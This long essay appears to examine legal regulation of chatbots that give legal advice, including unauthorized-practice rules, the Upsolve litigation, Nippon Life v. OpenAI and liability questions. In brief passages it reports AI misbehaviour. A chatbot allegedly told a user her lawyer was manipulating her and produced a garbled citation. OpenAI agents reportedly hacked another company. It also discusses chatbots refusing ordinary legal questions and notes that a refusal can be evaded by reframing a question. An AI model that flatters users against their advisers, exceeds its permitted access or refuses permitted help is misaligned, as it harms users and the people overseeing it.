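North Carolina's conditions work because a template is finished before customers use it, so a lawyer can read every clause the software might insert. A chatbot writes new text for each person, so a lawyer can review only samples. A chatbot that passes that review could still give the next customer the wrong deadline.

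A single message can also turn a conversation from information into advice. If the borrower asks how long creditors have to sue over a credit card in New York, "three years" is information. If the borrower then adds that their last regular payment was in May 2022, any useful reply applies the rule to their facts. The company didn't plan that exchange. It could train the chatbot to refuse at this point, but the borrower could ask the same question about an imaginary friend to get around the refusal.

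It is also hard to say who would be practising law. The Missouri judge relied on the people who had programmed LegalZoom's software with rules for Missouri customers. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic needs to write a rule about New York debt for their chatbots to answer questions about it, because the models learned from other people's writing. A company could argue that none of its staff exercised legal judgement, and an opponent could reply that this makes the advice more dangerous, since no lawyer checked it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a pending suit by an insurer, is one of the first to raise the question of who is practising law.

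Lucian Pera, a legal ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal that using AI isn't the unauthorized practice of law, because anyone, or anything, may provide legal information. This seems right for general explanations, but less convincing when a chatbot reads a borrower's summons and recommends a defence, which most definitions count as legal advice. Pera also wants states to pass exemptions because companies are uncertain about the law, which suggests that current law doesn't settle the question.

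A company also cannot solve the problem by getting a licence, however accurate its chatbot becomes. States license people who have studied law, passed exams and shown good character, and many prohibit companies from practising law.

### Upsolve's volunteers

The most important recent case on these rules was about legal help given by people rather than software. Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people file for bankruptcy without a lawyer, wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers with the state's one-page debt answer form.

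The volunteers would attend online training and work from a 12-page guide. For each defence, the guide listed questions to ask the client and explained whether to tick the box based on the answers. Volunteers would help only with cases in New York's Civil Court and would refer anyone who already had a default judgment to legal aid organisations. They would charge nothing and follow lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Clients would sign a statement acknowledging that the volunteers weren't lawyers and accepted no liability for the result.

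John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, wanted to be one of them. People in his community often asked him for legal help, and he had to refer them to agencies with long waiting lists. A petition with 114 signatures showed that people wanted his advice. Everyone involved in the case agreed that the plan would break New York's rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL).

In January 2022 Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the ban violated their First Amendment right to free speech. Judge Paul Crotty decided they were likely to win and issued an injunction that stopped the state from enforcing the rules against them. By May 2024 the volunteers had been advising New Yorkers for nearly two years, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), the law firm that represents Upsolve. The firm later called the programme a success, but it is not a neutral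 source on how the clients fared.

The state appealed. In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed with Upsolve that the ban restricted speech. The state had argued that it was regulating the work of applying legal knowledge, which happens before anyone speaks. The court replied that a volunteer who worked out the advice but never shared it would break no law.

But the appeals court decided that Crotty had applied too strict a test. When a law restricts speech because of what the speech says, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. The court found the UPL rules content-neutral because they apply equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors, and they don't stop anyone from discussing debt law in public. A content-neutral law only has to advance an important interest without restricting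 substantially more speech than necessary. In September 2025 the court cancelled the injunction and sent the case back for a decision under the less strict test.

The case went to Kaplan, who dismissed it in March 2026. Upsolve had argued that its volunteers would give reliable advice, but Kaplan held that this did not matter, because the question is whether requiring a licence protects people from the full range of unlicensed advisers who might offer formal help with a lawsuit. New York could have required a short course instead of a law degree, but under the easier test a judge can't strike down a law merely because a milder one might work.

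Both judges accepted that New York could train such volunteers, but they disagreed about how much a court should defer to the state. One weakness in Kaplan's position is that his main precedent involved a much lighter burden. In that case, a Virginia therapist who wanted to treat New Yorkers only had to prove that her Virginia licence was valid and take a course on recognising child abuse. To help people with a one-page form, Udo-Okon would have to spend years studying law, or complete two semesters of law school and find an approved programme to supervise him.

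On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to review the Second Circuit's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Upsolve also appealed the dismissal, so the case is back at the Second Circuit. Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief* argues that the state should have to produce evidence that the advice harms anyone, since Kaplan decided the case without any. Berry and Greenberg's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal* (2026) also supports Upsolve. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, and the volunteers have no protection in the meantime.

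Kaplan noted that Upsolve could put its guide online with the same advice about when to tick each box. A borrower could then paste the guide into a chatbot, describe the case and get roughly what a volunteer would have said. Upsolve's lawyer Betsy Sanz said similarly in a statement from the Institute for Justice (2026) that New Yorkers already get such advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots". The ruling therefore stops trained volunteers from helping, while borrowers can still use a chatbot that nobody has trained for the task.

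Even if Upsolve wins, the ruling may not protect software companies. The Second Circuit considered only advice from people and left open whether drafting court papers counts as speech. A company whose chatbot writes a borrower's answer to a lawsuit would have a weaker free-speech claim than a volunteer who explains a form.

### New laws on chatbots

New York's legislature has considered a ban aimed directly at chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would make companies liable for damage caused by a chatbot "impersonating certain licensed professionals". It began as a broad proposal. According to the law firm Dechert, users could sue anyone who owned, operated or deployed such a chatbot to recover their actual losses, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful. The company would have to tell users they were talking to an AI, but that notice wouldn't protect it from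 liability.

The New York bill's title suggests that it targets chatbots that pretend to be lawyers or doctors. Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that it would go far beyond impersonation and leave courts to guess when information becomes unlicensed practice. That would turn an already unclear distinction into a source of lawsuits. El-Yaouti's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that supporters want to keep businesses from misleading people who need professional help. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the sponsor's memo cites psychologists' warnings, so worry about chatbots as therapists seems to have been a large part of the motive.

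These descriptions date from before the Senate amended the bill in late May 2026. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill had not passed when it went to the Senate's Rules Committee on June 5. In October 2026, New York enacted a different chatbot law, which bans certain features of companion chatbots for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

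Other states have also focused on children and mental health. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes safety and disclosure laws in Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and a Tennessee law against AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. No state seems to have passed a law specifically about chatbots that give legal advice. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, list professional licensing among the six main subjects of chatbot bills, so more proposals are likely. For now, companies have to follow UPL rules that legislators wrote for people.

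### Enforcing the existing rules

Kaplan's reasons for requiring a licence seem to apply to chatbots too. A chatbot hasn't passed a character test and can't lose a licence for bad advice. Strict enforcement would also give companies a strong reason to stop their products from recommending steps that could make someone lose a case.

A state ban on legal advice from software would probably affect small legal tools first, because a company that sells only answers about debt can't claim its product has another purpose. To stop general chatbots from giving legal advice, a state would have to make them refuse ordinary questions about leases, wages and deposits. Companies could do this only crudely, and most of the people affected would have no lawyer to turn to.

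How much harm legal software could do depends on the type of case. Most people sued over a debt would otherwise lose by default, so even mediocre help is likely to be an improvement. A parent in a custody dispute can lose much more by following bad advice. The argument for strict enforcement is therefore stronger in custody cases than in debt cases, but most rules against the unauthorized practice of law don't distinguish between them.

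### Exempting software that carries a notice

Texas's approach gives companies certainty, because they can read the statute, add the notice and start selling. Pera suggests that the notice should also tell users that their conversations aren't confidential and that they have no lawyer-client relationship with the provider.

Notices probably don't change what people do, judging by the Princeton experiment with warnings. A notice would still correct the mistaken belief that a lawyer wrote the answer, but it wouldn't help the borrower spot a missing deadline. The exemption also may not cover a service that composes new advice for each customer, because the legislature wrote it with boxed software in mind.

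The National Center for State Courts has drafted a stricter version, based on North Carolina's. A company that sells AI legal help would have to register, tell users that no lawyer is providing the service, test its accuracy regularly, protect users' data and let them report errors, and it could not limit its liability. In return, offering the product wouldn't count as the unauthorized practice of law. Testing suits a chatbot better than North Carolina's review of templates, because a company can measure how often answers are wrong without reading every possible one.

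The draft has a large gap, though, because it doesn't apply to general-purpose models that their makers don't market for legal help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the tools most people use, would therefore have neither the new duties nor the new protection, and their status would remain as uncertain as it is now. A small company that built a better debt tool on top of one of them would have to register and accept full liability, while the maker of the general chatbot would not.

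### Trial schemes

A state can also let providers offer legal help under supervision while it tracks the results. Utah's Supreme Court started such a scheme, called a regulatory sandbox, in 2020. The court's office vets each provider and requires regular data on its services, including signs of harm to customers. It can suspend a provider that causes harm. A Stanford analysis of the first five years found some new services and little evidence of harm.

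This is encouraging for unlicensed legal services, but it shows little about chatbots, because no provider in the scheme had used advanced generative AI by August 2025. Companies may not want to build a business on a temporary permission, and supervision is expensive for the state. The ABA Journal reported in March 2025 that nearly thirty providers might leave after Utah tightened its rules. Washington and Minnesota are planning schemes specifically for legal technology.

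In September 2025, the office that regulates Colorado's lawyers adopted a policy of generally not pursuing developers of legal-help tools who meet certain conditions. According to IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety*, a lawyer must supervise the tool or oversee its quality. The provider must tell users that it isn't a lawyer, and users must acknowledge the limits of the service. The policy excludes higher-risk matters, those that involve prison, personal safety or custody of children.

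The policy will run for three years as a pilot. Officials could adopt it quickly because it changed no law, but for the same reason it gives developers no legal safe harbour. It records only how one office intends to use its discretion, so someone else could still sue a developer who follows it carefully.

### Banning only false claims to be a lawyer

The National Center for State Courts also offers a draft rule much like Alaska's. People would commit UPL only if they falsely presented themselves as lawyers and then represented others or gave legal help. Consumer-protection and negligence law would deal with bad products. Upsolve's volunteers and the $20 tool could both operate. The draft goes further than its explanation suggests, because someone who openly admitted having no licence could represent another person in court without committing UPL. The courts would have to keep such people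 out under their own rules.

A model bill from the privacy group EPIC (2026) uses consumer law in a similar way. It would require companies to ensure that their chatbots don't falsely claim to provide qualified legal advice. Regulators can already act against some false claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer.

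Consumer law works best when customers can see that something has gone wrong. Someone who loses a case because a chatbot left out a defence may never learn of the omission, and even someone who does may have lost too little to justify paying for a lawsuit. Relying on consumer law would therefore require an active regulator that tests products itself, which would be similar to the accuracy testing in the stricter exemption.

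### England and Wales

England and Wales already have a similar system. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people and firms: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work, including giving advice, writing contracts and drafting wills, and may charge for it. Doing reserved work without authorisation is punishable by up to two years in prison.

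An unauthorised company there could sell a chatbot that recommends defences to a debt claim, but it couldn't conduct the case. It might also break the law by drafting the defence, because preparing documents for court proceedings is reserved work. An individual who prepares such documents without payment is exempt, so Udo-Okon could have helped people there with their forms. Companies that want to do reserved work need authorisation. The solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield, an AI-based law firm for small debts, in 2025.

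Customers can't take a complaint about an unregulated adviser to the Legal Ombudsman, and the adviser need not carry insurance. Consumer law still requires reasonable care and skill, but customers may have to enforce it themselves. Parliament regulates immigration advice separately, so advisers in that field need authorisation, although anyone may give most other kinds of legal advice.

Wills provide some evidence on whether a licence improves quality. In 2011 the Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers to regulators, reported that experts had assessed 101 wills and failed about a quarter of them. Solicitors' wills failed about as often as those from unregulated companies. The Legal Services Board proposed adding will-writing to the reserved activities, but the government rejected the proposal in 2013.

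## Who bears the loss when the help is wrong

Licensing rules limit who may give legal help, but they don't compensate someone who loses money because the help was wrong. If the borrower in Brooklyn reads the chatbot's "yes, probably", never learns that they have to file an answer, and loses by default, they will owe $2,400 on a debt that was too old to sue over.

The cheapest remedy is to undo the mistake. A New York court can set aside a default judgment if the borrower has a reasonable excuse for not answering and a plausible defence. The borrower generally has to ask within a year. This borrower's defence is strong, but the excuse is less certain. State law expressly allows judges to excuse a default that a lawyer's office caused, but it has no such provision for chatbots, so the outcome would depend on the judge's view of people who rely on them.

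Someone who loses money because of a bad clause can first seek to recover it from the other party to the contract. If Alice gives Bob the car and the title and he doesn't pay, she can still sue him for the $5,000 he owes, so the gap in the chatbot's draft costs her only what she can't collect. The adviser's liability matters when neither the other party nor the court remedies the loss.

### Suing a lawyer and suing a chatbot company

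If a lawyer had missed the deadline, the borrower could sue for malpractice. The borrower would have to show that the lawyer had taken the case and fallen short of ordinary care, and that the borrower would otherwise have won. That last part is often the hardest to prove, but the expired time limit makes it fairly easy here. New York forbids lawyers to limit their liability for malpractice in advance. Many lawyers carry insurance that would pay, though most states don't require it.

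Small losses are hard to recover even when a lawyer caused them. On the usual one-third contingency fee, a second lawyer would earn $800 from a $2,400 malpractice claim, so few would take it. The borrower could sue in New York City's small claims court, which hears claims of up to $10,000, but would probably have to go without a lawyer.

The terms that chatbot users accept put them in a worse position. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use these terms to shift liability to users. OpenAI bars people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* reports that Anthropic revised its policy similarly in August 2025 and that both companies emphasise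 human oversight in sensitive fields such as law.

Read literally, OpenAI's rule forbids the borrower from asking ChatGPT whether their own debt is too old, though the rule may be aimed at people who use ChatGPT to advise others. ChatGPT answers such questions anyway, so OpenAI offers the help while keeping a written rule against relying on it.

OpenAI's terms for US consumers have also disclaimed accuracy, required private arbitration for most disputes, and capped the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more. Under that cap, a free user who lost $2,400 could recover $100, or about 4%, and someone paying $20 a month could recover $240, or 10%. Courts don't enforce every such cap, but the borrower would first have to find someone to challenge it.

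### The settlement that Dela Torre tried to undo

In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's legal help, Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, saying the help was used against it. Most of the story comes from the company's complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), which is hardly neutral because one of the lawyers named on it is an in-house lawyer whom the chatbot's user had accused of forgery.

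The user, Graciela Dela Torre, had long-term disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon, began paying her in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued with lawyers' help and settled in January 2024. She gave up every claim connected with the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

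A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement was based on errors. He replied that she had signed a release and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and asked the chatbot how to undo the settlement.

ChatGPT drafted a motion for Dela Torre under a federal rule that lets judges reopen cases for reasons such as fraud or new evidence. In it, she accused her former lawyer of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page and claimed she had seen some of the terms only later. The rule allows a year for such motions, and Dela Torre appeared in the case on January 22, 2025, two days before the year ran out. ChatGPT seems to have found a real legal option, though her chances were poor. The judge denied the motion in February, writing that "her second thoughts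 are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case. Nippon counts 30 more filings in the first case and 58 in the second, though it lists one document twice. Kalish puts the total at over 60. In one filing, a subpoena, she demanded surveillance records within five days. In another, she asked for medical proof that Nippon's lawyer had been hurt in an accident, after the judge had given him extra time.

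A filing also cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision that refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration. No such decision exists, but ChatGPT summarised it when Nippon asked. *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) identifies a real case of that name, a 2011 consumer case in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to compel arbitration. ChatGPT seems to have combined a real name with the wrong court, year and kind of dispute.

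### What Nippon has to prove

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Normally each side in an American lawsuit pays its own lawyers, win or lose, so Nippon needs a separate legal claim to recover those costs, and it makes three.

Nippon's first claim is interference with a contract. It must show that the settlement was a valid contract, that OpenAI knew of it, that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, that she broke it as a result, and that the breach caused a loss. The second claim is abuse of process, which requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of the court's procedures. The motive here is Dela Torre's alleged wish for revenge, and Nippon accuses OpenAI of aiding her. The third claim is the unauthorised practice of law.

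Illinois has two laws on unauthorised practice, and Nippon sued under only one, the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s. Under that act (*705 ILCS 205/1*), "no person" may practise as an attorney without a licence. The remedies include actual damages and a penalty of up to $5,000, which goes to a legal aid foundation.

The other law, from 1917, looks like a better fit, as Kalish points out. The Illinois General Assembly's *705 ILCS 220/1* bars corporations from providing legal advice, which is almost exactly what Nippon accuses OpenAI of doing. But the penalty is a fine of at most $500, according to FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 705. Courts § 220/3. Penalty* (2025), and the older full text in Justia's *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (2005) does not provide for damages. The law also exempts nonprofit corporations, and one of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation,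 is a nonprofit.

Nippon probably chose this law because it allows a plaintiff to recover money. But Nippon has to persuade a judge that a rule written for unlicensed individuals also covers a company whose software wrote the documents. "Person" in an Illinois statute can include a company, so that word alone may not protect OpenAI. OpenAI could also object that the Act directs complaints to the state's own courts.

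### Whether a tool can intend anything

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It wrote that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her own case could deal with any bad arguments. In reply to the interference claim, OpenAI argued that a program that predicts likely text can't have the knowledge the claim requires, according to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026).

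Nippon answered that OpenAI is the defendant, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. According to Kalish, Nippon argues that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon also cites legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and plan in ways the law usually treats as signs of intent. OpenAI replied that persistence isn't enough, because the question is whether the AI desired the result.

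Nippon later drew the judge's attention to OpenAI's report on an incident in which its agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as "knowing" certain facts, which Nippon says contradicts the company's court papers. Engineers often talk this way about software without meaning that it has a mind, so the point may be more effective as rhetoric than as a legal argument.

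Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while calling it a word predictor. Both descriptions can be true, because a tool such as a calculator can be useful without intending anything. OpenAI's filing also more or less claims that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge "of any degree", which is harder to believe of a program that passed the bar exam.

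The argument over whether ChatGPT can intend anything may be getting more attention than it merits. For the interference claim, Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement, and automated monitoring of millions of chats is weak evidence of that. The unauthorised-practice claim doesn't require anyone to have wanted Dela Torre to break her contract, so it could survive even if the other two claims fail.

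No judge has ruled on any of this yet. In July 2026, Forrest and Caravello reported in *Containment and Counsel* that OpenAI's motion was on hold while the court considered moving the case to another judge. On October 9, Kalish still described the case as pending.

### Why the opponent sued first

Dela Torre herself hasn't sued OpenAI. She complained in a court filing that Nippon, the insurer, was attacking a tool made for people like her. If Nippon wins, it will get the money, and the court order it wants would stop ChatGPT from helping her.

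Opponents have two advantages over users in suing OpenAI. Nippon never accepted OpenAI's terms, so the cap and the arbitration clause don't bind it. Its $300,000 is also worth suing over, unlike the borrower's $2,400. Mark McCreary, a lawyer Bayles interviewed, expects OpenAI's ban on legal advice to protect it against later claims. That seems more likely for claims by users than by their opponents.

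The ban may also help Nippon. Nippon dates the wording to October 29, 2025, after most of the filings, and argues that the change shows OpenAI had known about the problem and done nothing. A commentator in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* thinks this argument could work. But a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on October 3 already has the same clause, so Nippon's date is at least a few weeks too late. Federal courts also generally refuse to treat a later precaution as proof of earlier fault.

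### Other grounds for a claim

A user could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss. A lawyer's duty comes from agreeing to act for a client, and OpenAI would deny that it had agreed to do so. Causation may be even harder to prove. A court compares what happened with what would have happened without the mistake, so a borrower who would have ignored the summons anyway lost nothing because of the chatbot's answer. Someone who dismissed a good lawyer on the chatbot's advice would have a stronger claim.

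Product liability doesn't require a professional relationship, but the user would have to show that a defective design or inadequate warnings caused the harm. The Daily Journal's *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice?* adds another possible basis for a claim, marketing that led people to rely on the product's legal analysis. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that the Nippon case belongs under product liability because nothing in ChatGPT's design stopped it from crossing from legal information into legal practice. A disclaimer wouldn't fix that kind of defect.

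The main obstacle to product liability claims is that most American states don't allow them for purely financial losses, which are what bad legal help usually causes. The European Union's new rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, count software as a product and cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but they also exclude purely financial losses.

This probably explains why users have sued over health advice first. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

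A claim for breach of contract requires a promise, and companies that offer general chatbots promise very little in their terms. If a small company advertised "we file your answer on time," a customer could hold it to that promise.

To prove that advertising was misleading, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that any customer lost a case. In its case against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer", the commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. The order, finalized in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

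Only the commission can enforce the federal rule, but many states let customers sue under similar state laws. State officials have started to use these laws against OpenAI. Eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued that month over harmful advice and addictiveness to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). These suits are mainly about safety, but a ruling on what a chatbot company may claim would also affect legal advice.

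### Product or speech

American courts have long protected publishers from claims over wrong information. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after trusting a mushroom encyclopaedia, because the ideas in a book aren't a product and the publisher had no duty to check them. The court said aeronautical charts were different because pilots use them more like a compass. A chatbot's answer about a filing deadline resembles a book because it conveys information in words, but it also resembles a chart because people may use it as a tool.

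In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech. The case settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's libel claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned that answers could be wrong. In the Princeton experiment, warnings did little to change people's trust, but they can evidently still help protect a company in court.

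In March 2026, juries decided two cases against Meta over the design of its social media platforms. One ordered $375 million in penalties, and the other awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube. A state brought the first case under a consumer-protection law, and the second concerned harm to a person's mental health. The Nippon case differs from both because it involves a company trying to recover its legal fees, so Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) goes too far in calling the legal setup identical.

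OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The commentator in The Indiana Lawyer draws this comparison. But ChatGPT writes its own answers, so the protection may not apply.

### Bills on liability

An earlier version of New York's chatbot bill let users sue for their losses. According to Forrest and Caravello, the version amended in May would forbid companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be a crime for a human, and would require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. Only the attorney general could enforce it. The borrower would get nothing under this version, because the chatbot that gave the bad answer never pretended to be a lawyer. New Hampshire has a broader bill.

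In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. The RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead shield developers from liability when professionals such as lawyers use their tools, leaving the loss with the lawyer and the lawyer's insurer. Neither seems to have passed.

### Paying for mistakes without losing the help

Liability would pay some victims and give companies a reason to fix errors, but the cost has to fall somewhere. Suppose a company sells a $20 tool for answering debt suits, and one customer in a hundred loses $2,400 because of its mistakes. If the company had to pay, the average cost would be

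0.01 × $2,400 = $24

per customer. The price might rise to $44, which is still far below the $1,525 that a lawyer would charge for five hours in Michigan. A specialised tool could probably bear this, and could insure against it.

A general chatbot has no separate price for legal questions, so the easiest way for the company to avoid the $24 liability cost is to refuse them. The company also has to compensate customers for wrong answers without sharing in the savings from right ones. If the tool helped thirty out of a hundred borrowers defeat claims of $2,400 each, they would save $72,000 in total, but the company would receive none of it and would still have to compensate the one customer it had failed. Full liability for every wrong answer could therefore end a service that did far more good than harm.

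McCreary warns that a win for Nippon could scare companies into restrictions that would anger many users. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told Bayles that policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with the alternative, which for many people is facing a bank or a landlord alone. But Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts said that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". Engstrom's argument seems right for the borrower, who would probably have lost by default. It is much weaker for Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and correct advice before she asked the chatbot.

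A narrower rule would hold companies responsible only for skipping inexpensive precautions, such as asking which state the user lives in or telling anyone with a summons to confirm the deadline with the court. Another such precaution would be to stop a model from telling people that their lawyer is manipulating them merely because the lawyer said no. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people they can't do what they want. Under such a rule, Dela Torre might have a claim of her own, regardless of the outcome of Nippon's claim.

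## Running a low-cost legal service built on a language model

These precautions cost least when they are built in from the start. Anyone who sets up or funds a legal service built on a language model has to choose which problem it will handle and which sources it will use, decide which answers a person will check and when a lawyer takes over, and find out whether customers end up better off. The licensing rules where customers live determine whether the service may operate.

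### A narrow problem with standard facts

A good first problem for a low-cost service is one where most cases depend on the same few documented facts. Debt suits are a good choice, since the summons and some bank statements contain most of what the borrower's answer needs. Clearing old criminal records is another. Hsu (2026), in *This lawyer believes in second chances. Now AI is providing a boost*, reports that an app from Rasa Legal, an American nonprofit, is helping people do this at an unprecedented pace. Custody disputes are a poor choice because the facts differ in every family.

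Garfield, an AI-based law firm in England, collects unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the creditor first uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and looks up the debtor in the company register to see if it is solvent. It then drafts either a polite reminder or a letter before action, which warns of a lawsuit. The creditor checks the facts before the letter goes out. If the debtor replies, Garfield drafts a response. It can also issue the claim, apply for a default judgment, answer a defence and assemble the papers for trial.

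Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, software that follows rules specialists have written. The client supplies the facts and the system supplies the procedure. This division makes sense for any such service, because court rules are the same in every case and the model is less likely to get a deadline wrong if it doesn't have to generate it.

### How Garfield got its licence and what it has recovered

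The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield in spring 2025 after eight months of questions about how the firm would check its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not suggest case law, where models are most likely to make things up, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Unlike most chatbot users, a client who loses money because of Garfield's mistake can hold someone responsible.

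At launch the founder, Philip Young, personally checked every document, but the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, noted that this wouldn't be viable if the firm grew. Young planned to switch to checking a sample, chosen by risk. The firm's prices make sampling almost unavoidable. It charges £2 for the polite reminder, £7.50 for the letter before action and £50 for the claim form and the statement of the claim, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. If a solicitor's time cost the firm £60 an hour, two minutes of checking would use up the price of a reminder.

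Garfield won its first contested trial in June 2026, for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant whose client hadn't paid. Interest had raised the debt from about £5,000 to £7,000. She used Garfield for everything up to the trial, including four witness statements and a response to the client's counterclaim. A barrister then argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and the judge awarded her the full sum, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*.

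She paid Garfield about £400. Court fees of £455 and £345 brought the total to about £1,200 before the barrister's fee. The Lawyer Portal (2026) estimates that a solicitor would typically charge around £2,500 for the claim documents alone in a disputed debt case. The software therefore removed most of the cost of the paperwork but did not reduce the court or barrister's fees.

The firm says that in just over a year its users started more than 600 claims and that it "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for them, or about £830 per claim started. These figures don't show how many creditors got their money, because one £7,000 claim adds as much to the total as seventy £100 claims.

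Garfield works for creditors, the opposite side from the borrower in Brooklyn. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* found that its users ranged from sole traders to very big companies, and included doctors collecting from patients. Young argues that defendants benefit too, because they receive properly presented claims. That argument seems fair when the defendant is a business that hasn't paid a freelancer. But if chasing a £100 debt becomes worthwhile, more people who can't afford a lawyer will receive court papers, and some of them won't answer. A funder who wants to narrow the justice gap should put at least as much money into tools for defendants as into tools for claimants.

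### Fixing the sources

The simplest way to limit a model's errors about the law is to have it answer only from pages that the service has chosen and keeps up to date. Alaska's courts did this for probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the free chatbot uses only the court's self-help pages, and each answer links to the pages it draws on.

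A Finnish prototype at lagen.fi is designed around citing the law. Talk by Students' *Can AI Help Ordinary People Access Legal Information?* (2026) describes how a master's student in Turku interviewed fifteen prospective users and found that not knowing the words to search for the law was a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. The prototype therefore rewords the question before it searches, writes the answer from the Finnish statutes it finds, shows the relevant section prominently, and offers a route to human legal help. Practising lawyers checked its answers, and users in six rounds of testing liked that it was open about its limits. It isn't ready for the public, partly because it has no case law and doesn't handle ambiguous questions well.

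Courtroom5, an American company for people in court without a lawyer, instead adds tools to a general chatbot. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin* (Ebron, 2026) describes a free app inside ChatGPT that suggests which claims may apply to a dispute, calculates deadlines and lists next steps. It covers debt, eviction and family matters but not immigration, bankruptcy or criminal cases. The deadline calculator matters most for someone like the Brooklyn borrower, but at launch it covered only fifteen states. ChatGPT may also answer from its general knowledge without using the app, so Ebron, who co-founded the company, advises people to mention Courtroom5 by name, which many won't know to do.

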